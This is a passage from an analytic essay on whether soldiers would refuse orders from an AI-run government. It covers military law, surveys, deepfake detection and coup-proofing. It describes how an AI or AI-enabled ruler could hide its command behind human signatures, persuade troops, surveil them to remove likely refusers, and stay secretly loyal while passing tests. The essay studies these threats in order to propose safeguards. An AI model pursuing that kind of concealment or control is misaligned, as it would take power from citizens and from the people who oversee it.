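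A colonel who signs a draft unread has done more than that lieutenant colonel, who signed nothing, so the squad would probably commit at least the lesser offence by refusing. That offence carries at most six months in prison, rather than five years. The squad might be punished less because a machine wrote the draft, but that would not by itself entitle them to refuse.

They would have a better argument if the law required the colonel to make the decision himself. American courts require this for general orders, which apply to a whole command. The Orders Project explains that the commander with authority to issue such an order must personally decide to issue it, though someone else may sign for him. In *United States v. Bartell* (1991), a Marine questioned a general order that the commanding general had not signed. The court upheld it as the general's own order, signed by another person at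 his direction. A general order might therefore be invalid if an AI made the decision and the authorised officer only signed it. So might a detention order, if the statute allowed detention only when the colonel was personally satisfied that the man was dangerous.

The lieutenant at the door is unlikely to know any of this. He sees a signature and may presume that the colonel checked the order before signing it. The colonel's failure to read the draft would be more useful to the detained man's lawyer some weeks later than to the lieutenant.

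### Nobody signs

Now suppose the same instruction reaches the lieutenant's phone directly from the system, and no officer has seen it. Article 90 no longer applies, because no superior officer gave a command. Article 92's rule on orders from members of the armed forces does not seem to apply either. In *United States v. Miller* (2008), an air force reservist challenged a urine test because the letter ordering it came from a civilian technician without command authority. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces invalidated the test, partly because nothing connected the letter to a legitimate exercise of command. An instruction sent without a commander's involvement has the same defect.

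A government could fix this by having a general sign a regulation that requires troops to carry out the tasks the system assigns. Refusing a task would then mean disobeying the general, which carries up to two years in prison. Defence lawyers could argue that the regulation was too vague. One court found that an order to follow the instructions of one's sergeants lacked enough content to enforce, though it was ruling on Article 90. Prosecutors could also charge dereliction of duty, which requires no order because a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service can create the duty. A court might treat ignoring the system's instruction much like ignoring an alarm on guard duty.

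Such a regulation would also stay in force after another officer replaced the general, because a general order lasts until it expires or someone rescinds it. Soldiers could therefore be following an AI under a rule that a human signed years earlier for a much more limited system. Requiring every order to name a human author would prevent this.

Soldiers and police would have the clearest legal grounds to refuse if an AI had openly taken command and displaced the lawful government, because nobody with legal authority would have given the order. But they would need an independent court to confirm that, and there might not be one.

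### Lawful orders in an unlawful plan

Most orders from an AI-run government might be lawful when judged one at a time. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) describes, without reference to AI, how a government can disable a constitution through a series of steps that each have legal authority, such as emergency powers, deployments that meet the letter of the law, and loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions. He compares these steps to the seams on a warship's hull, because an onlooker can't tell from them what the welder is building.

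Shulkitas does not want officers to refuse such orders, because a military that refused them would place its own judgement above that of the elected government. He proposes "deliberative friction", in which an officer puts his concern in writing to his commander and sends a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. Each officer sees only part of what is happening, but an inspector who collected many such letters might see a pattern.

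American courts have left very little room for anything stronger. In *United States v. Noyd* (1969), the military appeals court accepted that an order which looks valid can be illegal because it stems from a superior's unlawful command. If a president closed the bridges to stop parliament from voting, the sergeant's order to hold one of them might be illegal on that ground. But in the case of a soldier who refused to wear United Nations insignia, the judges would not consider whether the deployment was constitutional. They repeated an earlier ruling that the duty to disobey applies only to an act that is a crime and so plainly beyond the commander's power that nobody could rationally doubt it, a test that standing on a bridge does not meet.

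A German court was more generous to Major Florian Pfaff, who in 2003 refused to keep working on a military software project because his superiors could not rule out that it would support the war in Iraq. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him of disobedience in 2005 on grounds of freedom of conscience. His work was harmless in itself, but he objected to its larger purpose.

Shulkitas's proposal is realistic about what officers can know, and it would suit a slow transfer of decisions to software, in which each person notices only that some paperwork came back unusually fast. It would not stop an operation that finished before anyone read the letters, and the Seoul plotters hoped to move that quickly. If the commander let an AI draft his replies, the system that caused the objections would also be answering them. The copy to the inspector general therefore matters more than the letter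 to the commander, provided that a human reads it.

### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence posted a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The Pentagon opened an investigation of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law because he is a retired navy captain. Maurer rejects the charge of sedition but thinks Kelly went too far in claiming that the laws are clear, since they are clear about shooting prisoners but much less clear about nearly everything else.

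In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth censured Kelly and moved to reduce his rank in retirement. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his lawsuit continued.

By April, Trump had threatened to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran, which many specialists in international law said would be a war crime. IBTimes UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound To Reject Illegal* (2026) reports that Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general, thought many commanders were asking themselves whether they could obey. Hegseth had already removed more than two dozen senior generals and admirals and dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. Officers are supposed to take their doubts to military lawyers, as some did in Seoul, so having fewer independent lawyers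 probably means fewer refusals.

### What troops and officers say they would do

From 13 to 30 June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts polled 818 active-duty American troops. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Only 9% said they would obey any order. When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

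The respondents were less firm about particular orders. Carpenter and Santoso, who ran the poll, report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that only between a third and a half were willing to disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those asked the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. Reminding respondents that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. Some planned to shirk by creating diversions or "becoming violently ill".

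Senior officers show a similar gap. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey, run between August 2020 and May 2021, of 221 officers at three war colleges, which prepare lieutenant colonels and colonels for higher command. Just over 87% thought that the most senior officers could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise civilian order and remain loyal to a higher good. Asked what they would do themselves before resigning or being dismissed, about 35% supported carrying out an immoral order as slowly as possible, and about 15% were inclined to disobey it. Only 18.4% of the students responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. But *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, which draws on six months of fieldwork at a military college, also describes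 this view of an officer's duty as influential.

Even the lower figures probably overstate how many people would refuse. Survey respondents risk nothing by giving a brave answer, and they are given the facts, whereas a real order is likely to come with a legal justification and a deadline. They also answer alone and don't have to guess whether their comrades would back them. People are also bad at predicting obedience, as the students Milgram asked were. According to the paper on the war-college survey, no senior officer publicly resigned in protest during Trump's first term, although more than half of the respondents said they would probably do so if a civilian leader used the military for partisan ends.

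American forces faced a situation very like the Law of War Manual's example in September 2025, when they hit a boat that was allegedly smuggling drugs and then killed two survivors with another missile. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had ordered them to kill everyone, and it was still unclear in January 2026 whether the admiral in charge had understood this as permission for the second strike. One case can't show how often soldiers obey such orders, and these men were firing from a distance, but it suggests that a clear rule in a manual isn't enough to make soldiers refuse.

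The effect of the reminders in the poll is more encouraging, because it means many soldiers have not made up their minds. Lawmakers or lawyers who repeat the rule in public may change what some soldiers do. But an AI that wrote the training material and briefings could leave the rule out.

No study has examined what makes a soldier decide that an order is lawful. Maurer thinks, from his own experience, that soldiers are least likely to question an order when it is routine, the person giving it far outranks them, and they trust that person to have consulted a lawyer. An order to close a bridge, drafted by an AI and signed by a colonel they have served under for two years, would meet all three conditions.

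## Would soldiers know that an AI was giving the orders, and would they mind?

A court would usually treat an order that a colonel signed as the colonel's own, even if software wrote it. A soldier who objected to taking orders from a machine would therefore first have to find out that he was doing so. He would know at once if the AI commanded in its own name, but he would have very little evidence of its role if officers kept signing the orders.

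### One order under four arrangements

Suppose a government wants to empty a twelve-storey block of flats by Friday night. The order says the building is unsafe and gives the address, the time and a list of tenants. The police are short of people, so a sergeant and ten soldiers go from door to door. On the ninth floor they find a bedridden woman who is not on the list. The sergeant wants to know what to do with her, and why the government is clearing this block and not the identical one across the road.

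| Arrangement | What the sergeant sees | Whom he can question | What would tell him that no human decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | His lieutenant, and an order with the colonel's signature | The lieutenant, and through him the colonel who chose the block | Nothing on the day; only records showing that the colonel accepts every recommendation |
| Drafting | The same | The same people, though the colonel may not have read the order | An officer who can't explain the order without going back to the software |
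| Direct tasking | A message on his phone, perhaps with the colonel's name on it | The system, or a lieutenant who got the same message | No officer will say that he made the decision |
| Open command | A message in the AI's own name | The system, with no human above it | The message itself |

When the AI recommends, the colonel picks the block from its shortlist and can say why, perhaps because an engineer found cracks in the stairwell. When the AI drafts, the sergeant radios his questions up and gets a clear answer, with an ambulance booked for four o'clock, but he can't tell whether a person thought about it. He can't judge this from a quick reply, because honest staff officers also use AI to write quickly. He would learn more by questioning the colonel in person, since someone who has weighed a decision can usually say what worried him about it, but sergeants seldom get the chance.

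Direct tasking might give the sergeant better answers than he has ever had, within seconds and at any hour. But he would lose a lieutenant who can tell him to leave the old woman where she is and, unlike an AI, take the blame for that order.

### Recognising AI-written text

People are bad at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and readers did clearly better than guessing in only two of the 24 results on text. Many of the readers were professionals judging documents from their own field, such as surgeons reading research papers. A military order is more like those documents than like a conversation, because it has a fixed format and an impersonal style. However, many of the studies had fewer than 25 readers, so they could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. In one of them, two people who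 assessed university applications spotted nearly every AI-written statement.

People seem better at recognizing an AI when they suspect they might be dealing with one. In a study of 21 women that Ramos includes, participants answered correctly about 85% of the time when researchers had warned them that they might be chatting with an AI, and 52% of the time without the warning. Practice may help more than formal training. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raises accuracy only to about 55%, but people who write with AI every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that showed it was AI-written.

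AI-written text may be hardest to recognise when it is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified 58.6% of fabricated AI-written items as AI-written, but only 44.6% of legitimate ones. The study used GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Most of the details in an order to clear a building would be true, including the address, the hour and the tenants' names, so soldiers might not recognise that an AI wrote it.

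A soldier who recognised an AI's writing style in an order still wouldn't know whether an AI had made the decision. American military staffs already draft orders with AI, and a human clerk could type up an AI's decision in his own words.

### Recognising a cloned voice

A sergeant who doubted an order might telephone the colonel to check it, but software can now imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises, participants took a clone for the real speaker around 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they answered correctly about 60% of the time. Knowing the speaker may not help. In a study described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), researchers cloned a professor's voice and played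 it to people who knew him, and they correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), found somewhat better results. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, who spotted 71.2% of the fake clips overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such a system.) The players knew that about half the clips were fake, whereas a sergeant telephoning his headquarters would normally expect a person and would also be under pressure. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played recordings of scam calls to 22 people. Some of the calls used urgency or threats. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, often with some confidence, but the sample is too small to show that pressure caused the errors.

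Müller and Choong also found that people have become more suspicious of real voices. Players accepted 72.7% of genuine clips as genuine in 2021, but 64.1% in the newer study. This could hurt the opponents of an AI-run government more than the government itself. Conscripts in Algiers in 1961 believed the voice on their transistor radios, but if a minister broadcast today that he had lost control of his ministry, many soldiers might think the broadcast was fake.

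Armies use codes, secure networks and signatures, rather than recognising voices, to confirm that an order came through the proper channels. These would protect the sergeant against an impostor outside the army, but they wouldn't reveal an AI-run chain of command, because its orders really would come through those channels.

### What officers and soldiers think of military AI

A soldier who did find out might not mind. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in an imaginary war and rated their trust in it each time. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the AI's purpose, its precision and how much control humans kept. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise.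 Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when international rules applied, and when it was used for protection or intelligence gathering rather than strikes.

The sample was small. According to an article from Brookings, an American research institute, about what appears to be the same survey, there were nearly 100 responses, and they don't represent the armed forces. Lushenko also measured trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably, and deliberately left out legitimacy. An officer could trust an AI in this sense and still deny that it had any right to command him.

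Soldiers are more wary of AI when lives are at stake. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes experiments he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would do great harm to civilians. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The experiments found no automation bias.

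That is hard to reconcile with the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names. Nobody in the experiment had a commander demanding more targets, which may explain some of the difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think it likely that early reports of approvals within seconds were wrong, and that the strikes instead reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

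Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets the same aircraft test that Horowitz and Kahn had given to the public in nine countries. The cadets were less likely than civilians of similar age and education to trust the algorithm too much or too little. In realistic simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants sometimes gave no weight to an AI system's advice.

Soldiers evidently aren't in awe of machines. But everyone in these studies was judging advice they were free to reject, whereas the sergeant at the housing block has an order. The results also suggest that soldiers object to AI most when it proposes killing people and least when it does ordinary work, and an eviction is closer to ordinary work.

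### Public attitudes and Albania's AI minister

Civilians are divided about AI in government. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. About half of the Europeans were in favour, while most Americans were opposed. Supporters may only have meant that they dislike politicians, and most respondents had not yet used a chatbot. Still, the poll gives little reason to expect everyone to object to the idea.

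Albania has come closest to openly putting an AI in charge. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's website, as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Opposition members protested in parliament and called the appointment unconstitutional. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Albanians were reacting to an AI that appeared to be in charge but legally was not. Nobody had to enforce anything on Diella's orders either, so the reaction is better evidence of how opposition parties would respond than of how soldiers would.

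### Could an AI persuade soldiers who did mind?

An AI could also try to persuade reluctant soldiers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had members of the British public rate a policy, discuss it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rate it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a conversation about something else. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

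The AI seems to have won by giving much more information. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

These results suggest that an AI could write a convincing case for clearing the block. It might try to persuade the tenants first, so that soldiers would have fewer distressing evictions to carry out. But nobody in the experiments received an order or had to hurt anyone, and the largest sacrifice was a pound. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that briefed soldiers every morning could repeat its case, though Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

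The participants were also talking to strangers. A soldier hears the other side from people he lives with, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. An AI could probably persuade a private alone with his phone more easily than a platoon whose sergeant had already said he wouldn't do it. Opponents of the clearance could also use a persuasive AI.

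### The argument from ordinary orders

The main argument that soldiers would comply is that their orders might all be routine, so nobody would have to deceive or persuade them. The orders that officers have refused were mostly shocking, like the one Xu Qinxian refused in Beijing. A government that drifts away from human control might never need to give such an order. It would need people to guard a site, enforce an eviction or arrest a named person, which soldiers and police already do for human governments.

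Kulveit and colleagues describe how the drift could happen without anybody planning it. If AI systems use land, energy and raw materials more productively than people do, ordinary economic pressure could move those resources away from human needs. At first people could grow richer while losing influence, and the growth would hide the loss. The housing block might stand where an electricity company wants to build a substation for a computing centre. The tenants would receive compensation, and the sergeant could tell himself, correctly, that governments also used to clear houses for motorways.

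Both premises of this argument have weaknesses. People sometimes refuse ordinary work. Dutch policemen grew reluctant after a few weeks of arrests, and American patrol officers ignored software that sent them to streets they thought it was pointless to patrol. Ordinary orders can also turn into shocking ones. If eighty families barricade their doors and a thousand neighbours come to help them, the sergeant will soon ask whether he may shoot. A patient government could avoid this by offering more money or choosing another block, but it would have to do so wherever people resisted.

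A stronger reply is that the harm would eventually reach the soldiers' own families. Suppose the government clears one home in a hundred each year, regardless of who lives there, and each of the sergeant's ten soldiers cares deeply about three households. The chance that at least one of those thirty households loses its home is about 26% in the first year and 60% within three years. The soldiers could object without knowing anything about AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that even abhorrent systems in the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

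But the calculation assumes that the clearances are random. A government with good records could spare soldiers' relatives, which would reduce the chance to nearly zero. Even if it didn't, refusal might come too late. After three years the soldiers would have evicted many other people, and forces that have harmed the public have more to fear from a change of government. The government might also need the soldiers less by then.

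Soldiers might also have nobody to refuse. A soldier who won't shoot at a crowd knows whose orders he is rejecting and roughly what would happen if that ruler fell. But if his parents can't afford electricity because data centres have bid up the price, no officer ordered that, and soldiers can't stop it by refusing to protect a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another, so replacing a minister might change little.

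This reply is only partly right. A soldier can refuse to clear his mother's building without understanding who governs him, and if enough soldiers did the same, clearances would stop. But the wider loss of influence could continue through prices, contracts and laws that no soldier has to enforce in person.

### The argument that soldiers would refuse an AI

The main argument for refusal is that an AI commander would lack the ties that lead soldiers to obey a human one. It would not be a fellow citizen or have served alongside them, and their oaths to a constitution, a country or a crown don't bind them to serve a program. A human general also has a reputation. His soldiers know whether he looked after them in the last war, and he can promise to protect them afterwards and be disgraced if he doesn't. An AI would have to build from scratch the beliefs that Hume thought kept guards obedient,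 including the belief that it had a right to rule.

Open rule by an AI could also unite people who agree on little else, such as trade unionists, priests, nationalists and passed-over colonels, who would each have their own reason to object. Announcing it would also give soldiers the public signal that makes refusal easier to coordinate. The opponents would disagree again when they had to choose who should command instead.

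An AI might make up for some of this. It could keep the flag and the uniforms, itself swear to uphold the constitution, and build a reputation by paying wages on time and getting fewer soldiers killed. Some people would prefer it to the politicians they had, as Rama evidently hoped Albanians would. People also don't always refuse to obey those they dislike. Many volunteers did tedious work for a robot, and officials in occupied Europe kept working for rulers whom many of them hated.

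The argument for refusal fits open command best, but it also fits direct tasking when no human name appears on the instructions. The argument from ordinary orders fits recommendation and drafting, where the sergeant still answers to his lieutenant and sees the colonel's signature. It would probably also hold under direct tasking if each message carried an officer's name. The reply about soldiers' families applies to all four arrangements because it depends on what the orders do, not who gives them.

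An AI that understood this, or a human leader who relied on one, would have good reason to keep officers signing the orders. Soldiers would probably be hostile to open AI rule, but their hostility would then do more to keep the AI's role hidden than to prevent it from holding power. That hostility would endanger the government only if someone exposed the arrangement. The sergeant on the ninth floor is unlikely to be the one who exposes it. He would more likely hear of it from a clerk or staff officer who had seen how the colonel approved orders, and he would then have to decide whether the message was genuine.

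## Can a government make refusal too rare to matter, and what would prevent that?

Suppose a clerk did reveal how the colonel approved his orders, and many soldiers minded. The government might still survive if it had organised its forces so that their objections made little difference. Rulers did this long before AI, mainly to protect themselves from their own officers. Their methods, known as coup-proofing, include recruiting from favoured groups, creating rival units and giving rewards. These measures don't always make forces more willing to act against the public, and an army kept too weak to overthrow its ruler may also be unable to defend him.

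### Recruitment by group

Hafez al-Assad of Syria and his son Bashar filled the officer corps with Alawites, their own religious minority. Alawites were roughly a tenth of the population but, by most estimates, a large majority of career officers. When protests began in March 2011, the government relied on the units it trusted most, such as the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division, which the president's brother Maher controlled. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the next few years, but mostly alone or in small groups, and hardly any large unit changed sides with its commander and tanks. Alawite officers owed the Assads their careers and could expect revenge if the family fell.

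On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within about three days and Damascus on 8 December, while government soldiers threw away their uniforms and went home. The officers were still disproportionately Alawite, so recruitment can't explain why an army that had fought for years after 2011 gave up in less than two weeks.

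Inflation had also cut a soldier's pay to a few tens of dollars a month. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had done much of Assad's fighting. The rebels also promised to leave minorities alone, which may have made surrender look less dangerous. Assad raised the pay of career soldiers by half on 4 December, four days before he lost power. Favouring one group had kept his officers loyal only as long as they thought he could win.

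An AI has no family or sect to recruit from, but it could still favour a region or a minority and remind people in that group what might happen to them under anyone else.

### Rival and specialised units

A ruler can also divide his forces into several armies with separate commanders, so that a loyal army can fight a disloyal one. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It may protect him from a coup, but Dahl found in *Military Defection* (2016) that security forces were more likely to defect where rulers had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures.

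Dworschak (2020) argues in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that division itself is not the problem, since some governments divide their forces so that each can specialise. India, for example, has separate units for conventional war and for insurgencies. He examined 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006, and recorded for each year whether part of the security forces openly joined the opposition. He also scored how divided each country's forces were. A country with one force scores 3, while one with five forces, the largest of which has 70% of the personnel, scores about 5.

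In an otherwise average country with very little risk of a coup, moving from 3 to 5 cut the estimated chance of defection from 76% to 14%. Where the risk of a coup was high, more division appeared to make defection more likely, though this result is less certain. Dworschak thinks this is because rulers who fear coups divide their forces to weaken them.

Most countries would probably see a smaller fall than the one from 76% to 14%. Defection occurred in only 22% of the campaign-years in his data, and the 76% applies to an undivided force in a country near the bottom of the scale for coup risk. With a typical coup risk in his equation, the chance of defection falls from about 42% to 16%, which is still a large effect. But he counted only forces that openly changed sides, so specialised units might shirk as much as any others.

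He argues that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, and that a unit with the right training and equipment expects to win. In Tunisia, for example, the army was well funded under President Habib Bourguiba and helped put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984 without any known insubordination, though it resented the work. His successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and underfunded. In 2011 the units least able to face large crowds defected first, others joined them or stood idle, and Ben Ali lost power.

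An AI-run government might be able to divide its forces without losing as much coordination as governments usually do. Rulers who fear coups discourage joint exercises, so their armies cooperate badly. An AI could coordinate a riot squad, an eviction unit and an arrest team itself, without their commanders meeting. Each unit would be good at its job without knowing enough about the others to plan anything with them.

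### Careers and surveillance

Governments can also find willing people by making them worry about their jobs. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel used records of all 4,287 officers who served under Argentina's dictatorship of the 1970s and early 1980s. Officers who had performed poorly could not advance in the regular hierarchy and faced discharge. They were more likely to join the secret police, where doing unpleasant work could save their careers.

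These officers served because their alternatives were worse, and they did not need to believe in the government more than others did. Commanders may also have pushed their weakest men into work that nobody wanted, and the records can't fully separate this from ambition. In either case, the government got its enforcers from an ordinary promotion system. An AI with access to every personnel file could easily find officers who were about to lose their jobs, or change the promotion rules so that there were always some. But a failing officer has little reason to torture people for a government that won't last long enough to promote him.

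Surveillance lets a government act on disloyalty before it spreads. Armies have read soldiers' letters for generations, but human censors could read only a fraction. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and could not listen to everyone. A language model could read every message on army phones and note who complained and whom the others listened to. It would be most useful for finding the few soldiers with low refusal thresholds, whose example the rest would need to see before refusing themselves. It would also replace human censors, who might sympathise with what they read. According to Dworschak, earlier work on counterbalancing attributed its bad effects partly to grievances and partly to poor monitoring. AI could largely solve the monitoring problem.

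Such software would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers in a force of 200,000 would lead a refusal, and that the software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 900 leaders and 9,950 other people, so only one suspect in twelve would be a leader. A government that put them all in prison would create thousands of new enemies. If it quietly posted all 10,850 to distant depots instead, it would remove 90% of the leaders and lose about 5% of its force.

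Soldiers who knew about the surveillance would leave their phones behind or stop saying what they thought. The software would have less to read, and the government might overestimate its support. But the soldiers would also find it harder to learn that others agreed with them.

### How few people are enough?

Coup-proofing tries to raise the number of people who will obey, while machines reduce the number a government needs. If a task needs *N* willing people and the force has *F* members, the task fails once more than a fraction 1 − *N*/*F* of the force refuses. The figures below are for a force of 200,000.

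| Willing people the task needs | Share of the force that must refuse to stop it |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | More than 50% |
| 50,000 | More than 75% |
| 10,000 | More than 95% |
| 2,000 | More than 99% |

In the University of Massachusetts poll, between a third and a half of American troops said they would disobey orders such as shooting or starving civilians. If they all did, a task that needed half the force could be in doubt, but one that needed only one soldier in twenty would easily go ahead. The government could also choose its 10,000 from the most loyal group, the best-equipped units and the officers most afraid of dismissal, without having to win over the whole army. Some soldiers would refuse only if they thought enough others would join them, and they would be less likely to try because they would need far more people to join. Refusal could therefore become a very weak check while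 nearly everyone in uniform still had a job.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that a leader whose AI forces were loyal to him alone could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power. They think competition between armies would encourage them to adopt AI hastily. They imagine a government that buys robot soldiers during an international crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

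They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1. Less capable machines can also reduce the number of enforcers a government needs. For example, a curfew needs fewer policemen if a drone lets one of them watch ten streets. Sometimes a government needs no enforcers at all, as when a speed camera issues a fine or a bank freezes an account on instruction.

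The arithmetic has a weakness, because some soldiers are harder to replace than others. Suppose a fleet of armed drones needs 500 technicians and the country has only 600. The fleet stops if 101 of them refuse, about one in six. In February 1979 technicians of the Iranian air force mutinied at a base in Tehran, and the fighting that followed helped bring down the monarchy within days. An army that relies on machines may need fewer people but depend more on each of them, at least until it trains replacements or automates the repairs.

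The table also assumes that soldiers who refuse do nothing else. If 190,000 armed people turned against the government, the 10,000 who remained would need highly capable machines to defeat them.

### How far automation has gone

Armies have automated the choice of targets much further than the work of holding streets and buildings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack. Robots have also begun to do some of the fighting on the ground. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and flying drones, but people steered the machines remotely, and others had to load, charge and repair them.

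Removing the pilot from an aircraft does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed to operate it. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Most of them maintained it, handled its communications or studied its video. AI can now do much of the video analysis, but it can't yet change an engine at a desert airfield, and many people still handle the fuel, spare parts and ammunition.

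Much police work is harder to automate than a missile strike. A drone can tell a crowd to leave a bridge, but it can't carry a bedridden woman down nine flights of stairs. Governments may therefore need people for ordinary enforcement longer than they need them for killing. This makes full replacement a less urgent danger than the title of *AI-Enabled Coups* might suggest, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because people refuse to carry out ordinary enforcement less often than they refuse to kill.

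### A named author for every order

Several safeguards are meant to keep in place the people who might refuse. The simplest is a rule that every order must name the human who decided on it and is accountable for it, so that a lieutenant with doubts can call that person and a court can try them.

A signature requirement fails if signing becomes a formality. A colonel who signs 240 orders in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. A legislature could limit the number, or require him to write his reasons himself. Inspectors could also test him by putting a few obviously defective orders into his queue, with a block to keep them from reaching any soldier. Airports do something similar to check that X-ray screeners are paying attention, adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. If the colonel signed nine out of ten defective orders, his signature on a real one would be little evidence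 that he had reviewed it.

This test would measure whether officers read their orders. An officer who reads a cruel order carefully may still approve it, but he at least has the chance to refuse.

### Protected ways to object

Soldiers and police would refuse more often if refusing did not ruin them. Any German soldier can already write to a parliamentary commissioner without going through his superiors. Complaints need to go to someone outside the chain of command because superiors can ignore them, as they did when Colleen Taylor, an Australian welfare employee, warned them about the automated debt scheme Robodebt.

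A private complaint protects the person who makes it, but others with the same objection don't learn that they aren't alone. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic suggested letting a victim of harassment lodge a complaint with a third party, who would pass it on only if somebody else accused the same person. Soldiers could lodge objections in a similar way. A sergeant might state that he would refuse to clear a building if 200 others in his brigade said the same, and nobody would see his name until they had.

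This would address the fear of being the only one to refuse. Under American law it might also count as mutiny, so legislators would have to protect it explicitly. They might reasonably hesitate, because a system that helps soldiers refuse a massacre could also help them block a lawful order from an elected government. Its records would also be very useful to a government that wanted a list of objectors. A court might be able to keep the records safe, but only on computers that the AI running the chain of command could not read.

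### Several suppliers and limits on weapons

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers matters because an AI could be secretly loyal to somebody, such as the head of the company that built it. It might behave well in every test and act on that loyalty only after an army had deployed it. If one system in four were disloyal, the other three could still oppose it, as long as they didn't share the same flaw. That may not hold, because companies copy each other's methods and one system may help to build the next.

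Limits on autonomous weapons would slow the replacement of soldiers more directly. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors would struggle to verify them. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. There is no comparable measurement for AI that experts on both sides would accept. A software update might also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight.

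A legal cap on the number of armed machines that police and soldiers may use at home would do more to keep refusal possible than a definition of autonomy, because it would limit how many people the machines could replace. Inspectors could also count machines more easily than they could judge how autonomous the machines were. A cap would not stop a government willing to break its own law. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power, but expects this to be harder if they are already in place and widely supported.

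### AI that refuses

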